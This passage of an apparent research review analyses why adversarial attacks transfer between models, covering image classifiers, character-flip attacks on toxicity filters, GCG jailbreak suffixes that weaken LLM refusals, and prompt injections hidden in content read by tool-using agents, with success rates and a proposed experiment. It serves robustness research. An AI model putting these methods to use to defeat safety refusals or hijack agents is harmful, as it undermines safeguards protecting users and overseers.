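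The gradients of the five models were almost at right angles to one another. Most attacks made on one model to cause any error still succeeded on the others, although by the formula they should have had little effect. Part of the explanation is that even a small cosine can be meaningful when an image has about 150,000 pixel values. Two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even 0.05 would be a far closer match than chance. The changes were also large, typically shifting a pixel value by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a linear estimate can fail over that distance.

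Liu and colleagues found a closer match between the models' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes. They started from a photograph of an anemone fish and moved either along VGG-16's gradient or in a random direction. All five models stopped giving the correct label sooner along the gradient. Moving against the gradient also reached the boundary sooner than moving in the random direction, although a linear estimate would predict a lower loss there. This was only one photograph, but it suggests that models can share a sensitive direction even when their slopes at the starting point differ.

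In the same picture, VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong labels inside the region it labelled correctly, and no other model had one. An attack that stops in such a hole fools only VGG-16, which may be why the smallest successful changes transferred badly.

Liu and colleagues then submitted altered photographs to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They didn't know its model or training data, its labels differed from ImageNet's, and they prepared the attacks without querying it. Of the photographs aimed at a chosen label, 57% of those made on VGG-16 and 76% of those made on four models together received labels unrelated to their content. Only 2% of the VGG-16 photographs and 18% of the four-model ones received labels close to the chosen one. The researchers judged closeness by eye, so these figures are approximate, but using several source models evidently helped on a closed system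 as well.

A toxicity classifier with two labels can make only one error on a toxic comment, so DistFlip did not have to steer a model towards one wrong label among a thousand, which is harder. Getting a chat model to comply with a harmful request is more like aiming for a chosen label, because an attack that only confuses the model fails.

### Features that models share

Aligned gradients or boundaries still need a cause. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that models trained on similar data learn the same fragile but useful patterns. They define a feature as a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

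average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

average of min over δ of [ y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

Suppose cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. The shape of the ears might give an average of 0.8 and a faint texture in the fur an average of 0.3. If an attack can shift either feature by up to 0.5, the ears still average 0.3 in the worst case, but the texture averages −0.2 and points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using both features. A second classifier trained on similar photographs will probably learn to use the texture too, so a change that reverses it will fool both classifiers.

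To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training image slightly so that a standard classifier gave it a different label, for example "cat" for a picture of a dog. They then trained a new classifier on the altered images with these wrong labels. The training set looked mislabelled throughout to a person, but the new classifier still labelled unaltered test images well. The small changes must therefore have contained information that classifiers can use to recognise real cats.

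Critics accepted the result but questioned how much it explains. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the changes also contained faint traces of robust features, which accounted for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit aberrations in one classifier and reflect nothing in the data. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a model can't learn anything general from these. Like the hole in VGG-16, such errors would not be expected to transfer. So shared features can explain the attacks that transfer without explaining every successful white-box attack.

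Robust and fragile features may also not separate cleanly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) describes the two as entangled and uses this to build attacks that transfer to other models and make them predict the label the attacker chose.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found that attacks transferred better from adversarially trained models than from standard ones. This seems to conflict with the theory, because adversarial training should remove fragile features and so might be expected to yield fewer transferable attacks. They computed attacks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs using four small architectures, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version, and tested them on larger models. Attacks from the adversarially trained sources lowered the accuracy of standard targets to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for attacks from standard sources.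 The gap was much wider on adversarially trained targets, where accuracy was 13.2% under attacks from adversarially trained sources and 48.1% under attacks from standard ones.

Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained models rely on the parts of an object, such as an ostrich's head and legs, and that other models use these too. The size of the changes may reconcile this with Ilyas and colleagues' account. The adversarial training allowed shifts of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, while the attacks allowed 16, and a feature that survives the smaller shift may not survive the larger one. (The accuracy figures also include mistakes unrelated to the attacks, because the adversarially trained models labelled only 50% to 72% of unaltered images correctly. This doesn't affect comparisons between sources on the same targets.)

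Testing a model against attacks from a single source model is therefore not enough to measure how exposed it is. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) consider it infeasible to test every possible source model and propose choosing some whose internal activations resemble the target's and some whose do not. They have not yet tested this proposal.

### Does any misspelling work?

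Text classifiers may be vulnerable for a more mundane reason. Suppose a classifier adds up the weights of the words in a sentence and subtracts 1. "Stupid" has a weight of 3, while "you", "are" and all unknown words have a weight of 0. "You are stupid" then scores 2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 88%. If one changed letter makes "stupid" an unknown word, the score drops to −1 and the probability to 27%. Almost all of the 570 possible flips in that word have the same effect. An attacker doesn't need a gradient, because any English speaker could guess that "stupid" matters.

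This explanation and the others make different predictions about DistFlip:

| Explanation | Which attacks should transfer | If random letters replaced the ones DistFlip chose |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | Those from a source whose gradients resemble the target's | Transfer should fall, most on closely aligned targets |
| Shared features | Those that alter patterns found in both models' training data | Transfer should fall on most targets with similar training data |
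| Rare words | Any misspelling of a telling word, from any source | Transfer should hardly change |

The first two rows are compatible, since shared features could be the reason that gradients align. The last row is the competing explanation, because if it is correct, most of what DistFlip learned from HotFlip is unnecessary for transfer.

The seven comments that Gil and colleagues print are consistent with this explanation. Ten of the eleven flips fall inside a swear word or another openly hostile word, and the eleventh is in a longer insulting phrase. In two of the comments, DistFlip-10 disguised a single swear word and the Perspective score fell from 0.79 to 0.07 each time. Random flips did poorly on the source model, but this doesn't count against the explanation, since they could land anywhere in a comment and mostly missed the words that mattered.

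If every misspelling hid an insult completely, though, more comments should have changed label on Perspective than the 42% that did, unless DistFlip+ often left a second insult untouched because the first change had already fooled the source model. Perspective also gave very different scores to different misspellings in 2018. More likely, hiding the right word accounts for much of the transfer and the choice of letter adds something, but nobody has measured how much.

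### Recent tests on language models

A language model that refuses a request has usually understood it, so attack strings can't work by hiding a word that reveals the request is harmful. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) looked for internal measurements that predict when these strings succeed. They used GCG to make 100 strings for each of 100 harmful requests on four open models, then tried the strings on other requests.

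Their measurements use a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. Write a for the activations on a request alone, a′ for those on the request with the string added, and v for the refusal direction. The string's push is

push = a · v − a′ · v

A string's push is how much adding it lowers a request's score along the refusal direction, so a drop from 5 to 2 is a push of 3. Strings with a larger push transferred more often, and requests that started with a low score were easier to attack. Movement at right angles to the refusal direction mattered less, and how much it mattered varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success.

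Strings made on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than strings made on Qwen did on Llama. Differences in how vulnerable the two targets are can produce this asymmetry, but a cosine alone can't, because it is the same in both directions. The adversarially trained image models showed the same asymmetry.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer to larger and newer models. They attacked agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email. The attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read and surrounds it with text optimised by GCG. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the instruction. Hofer and colleagues optimised the text on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, either for one task or for many together. They tested transfer only with attacks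 that had worked at least sometimes on that model.

| Model attacked | Text optimised for one task | Text optimised for many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% | Under 2% |

The attacks kept much of their success rate within the Qwen family and almost none of it on three of the four closed models. These rates are averages per attempt, unlike AmpleGCG's. The Qwen results may overstate how well the optimised text transfers, because a hidden instruction without such text already succeeded about 25% and 20% of the time in two of the four task areas on Qwen3-4B. Larger Qwen models may also follow some plain instructions.

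Gradients seem to have contributed little even on the source model. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based proposals with random ones and still kept whichever candidate lowered the loss, the success rate was about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version. Since a search can find these attacks without following the source model's gradient, comparing models' gradients may be a poor way to predict where the attacks will transfer.

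### Could distillation improve transfer?

A student's attacks might transfer better than its teacher's because the student can't reproduce every detail of thousands of attacks. Suppose the teacher's change to an image is the sum of a part c that also works on the target and a part q that works only on the source. If c and q are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 2, the cosine between the whole change and c is 1/√5, or 0.45. If q points in a different direction for each image, a student trained on squared error will partly average it away. If that halves q, the cosine rises to 0.71.

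But averaging over inputs removes only quirks that vary from input to input, so a blind spot that shows up in every comment would remain. Removing it requires averaging over source models. Liu and colleagues did this with four classifiers, but Gil and colleagues used only one.

Distillation can also discard part of what transfers. The best disguise for an insult may depend on the rest of the comment, and a student that defaults to its most common substitution will miss it. In the example above, a student that kept the whole quirk but only half of c would have a cosine of 0.24, compared with the teacher's 0.45.

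The evidence slightly favours a benefit from distillation, but it is indirect. Hofer and colleagues' many-task attacks did worse than their single-task attacks on the source model but better on Qwen3-32B, where the many-task attacks kept 76% of their success rate and the single-task attacks kept 40%. This is consistent with the idea that fitting many cases makes an attack less precise but more general, although a search produced each attack and no student was involved. SALSA beat its own training strings on GPT-4o, but the margin could be due to chance. AdvGAN usually transferred to defended models better than searches did, but it used a different loss, so distillation may not be the reason.

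### A controlled comparison

To settle the question for DistFlip, researchers would have to attack the same comments in several ways and submit all the results to the same fixed version of a target model. They should compare the attacks at equal numbers of flips, such as one, three and five, and have each attack continue to that number even if the source model changes its answer sooner.

| Attack | Positions | New letters |
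|---|---|---|
| HotFlip+ | Chosen by the search | Chosen by the search |
| DistFlip+ | Chosen by the student | Chosen by the student |
| Same positions | Copied from DistFlip+ | Random |
| Insult list | Random, inside words on a fixed list | Random |
| Fully random | Random, anywhere | Random |

The gap between HotFlip+ and DistFlip+ measures how much distillation helps or hurts the attack. The gap between DistFlip+ and the copy with random letters measures how much the choice of letter matters. If DistFlip+ lowered the average toxicity score by 0.23 and random letters in the same positions lowered it by 0.20, the rare-word explanation would explain most of the effect. If random letters lowered it by only 0.05, DistFlip would have learned something about letters that holds for both models. Comparing the insult list with the copied positions would show whether the student is better than a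 word list at finding places to attack.

The test would need more than the original 136 comments. By a standard calculation for two separate groups, a sample of that size reliably detects only differences of about 17 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%. Detecting a difference of ten points would take about 400 comments per attack, though using the same comments for every attack should reduce that number. Human readers would also have to check the altered comments that fooled the target, since random letters may make insults harder to recognise.

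The researchers could use open classifiers as targets if they hid the classifiers' parameters from the attacks. Afterwards, they could compute the gradients of any character-level target and check whether transfer rises with the cosine. They should also retrain the source model and the student several times to separate the effect of distillation from chance in training.

Finally, researchers could repeat the comparison using several source models. HotFlip+ would rank flips by their average effect on those models, and the student would be trained on the resulting searches. If distillation helps by dropping quirks of the source model, the student's advantage over HotFlip+ should be largest with one source and smaller with several, because averaging would already have removed most of the quirks.
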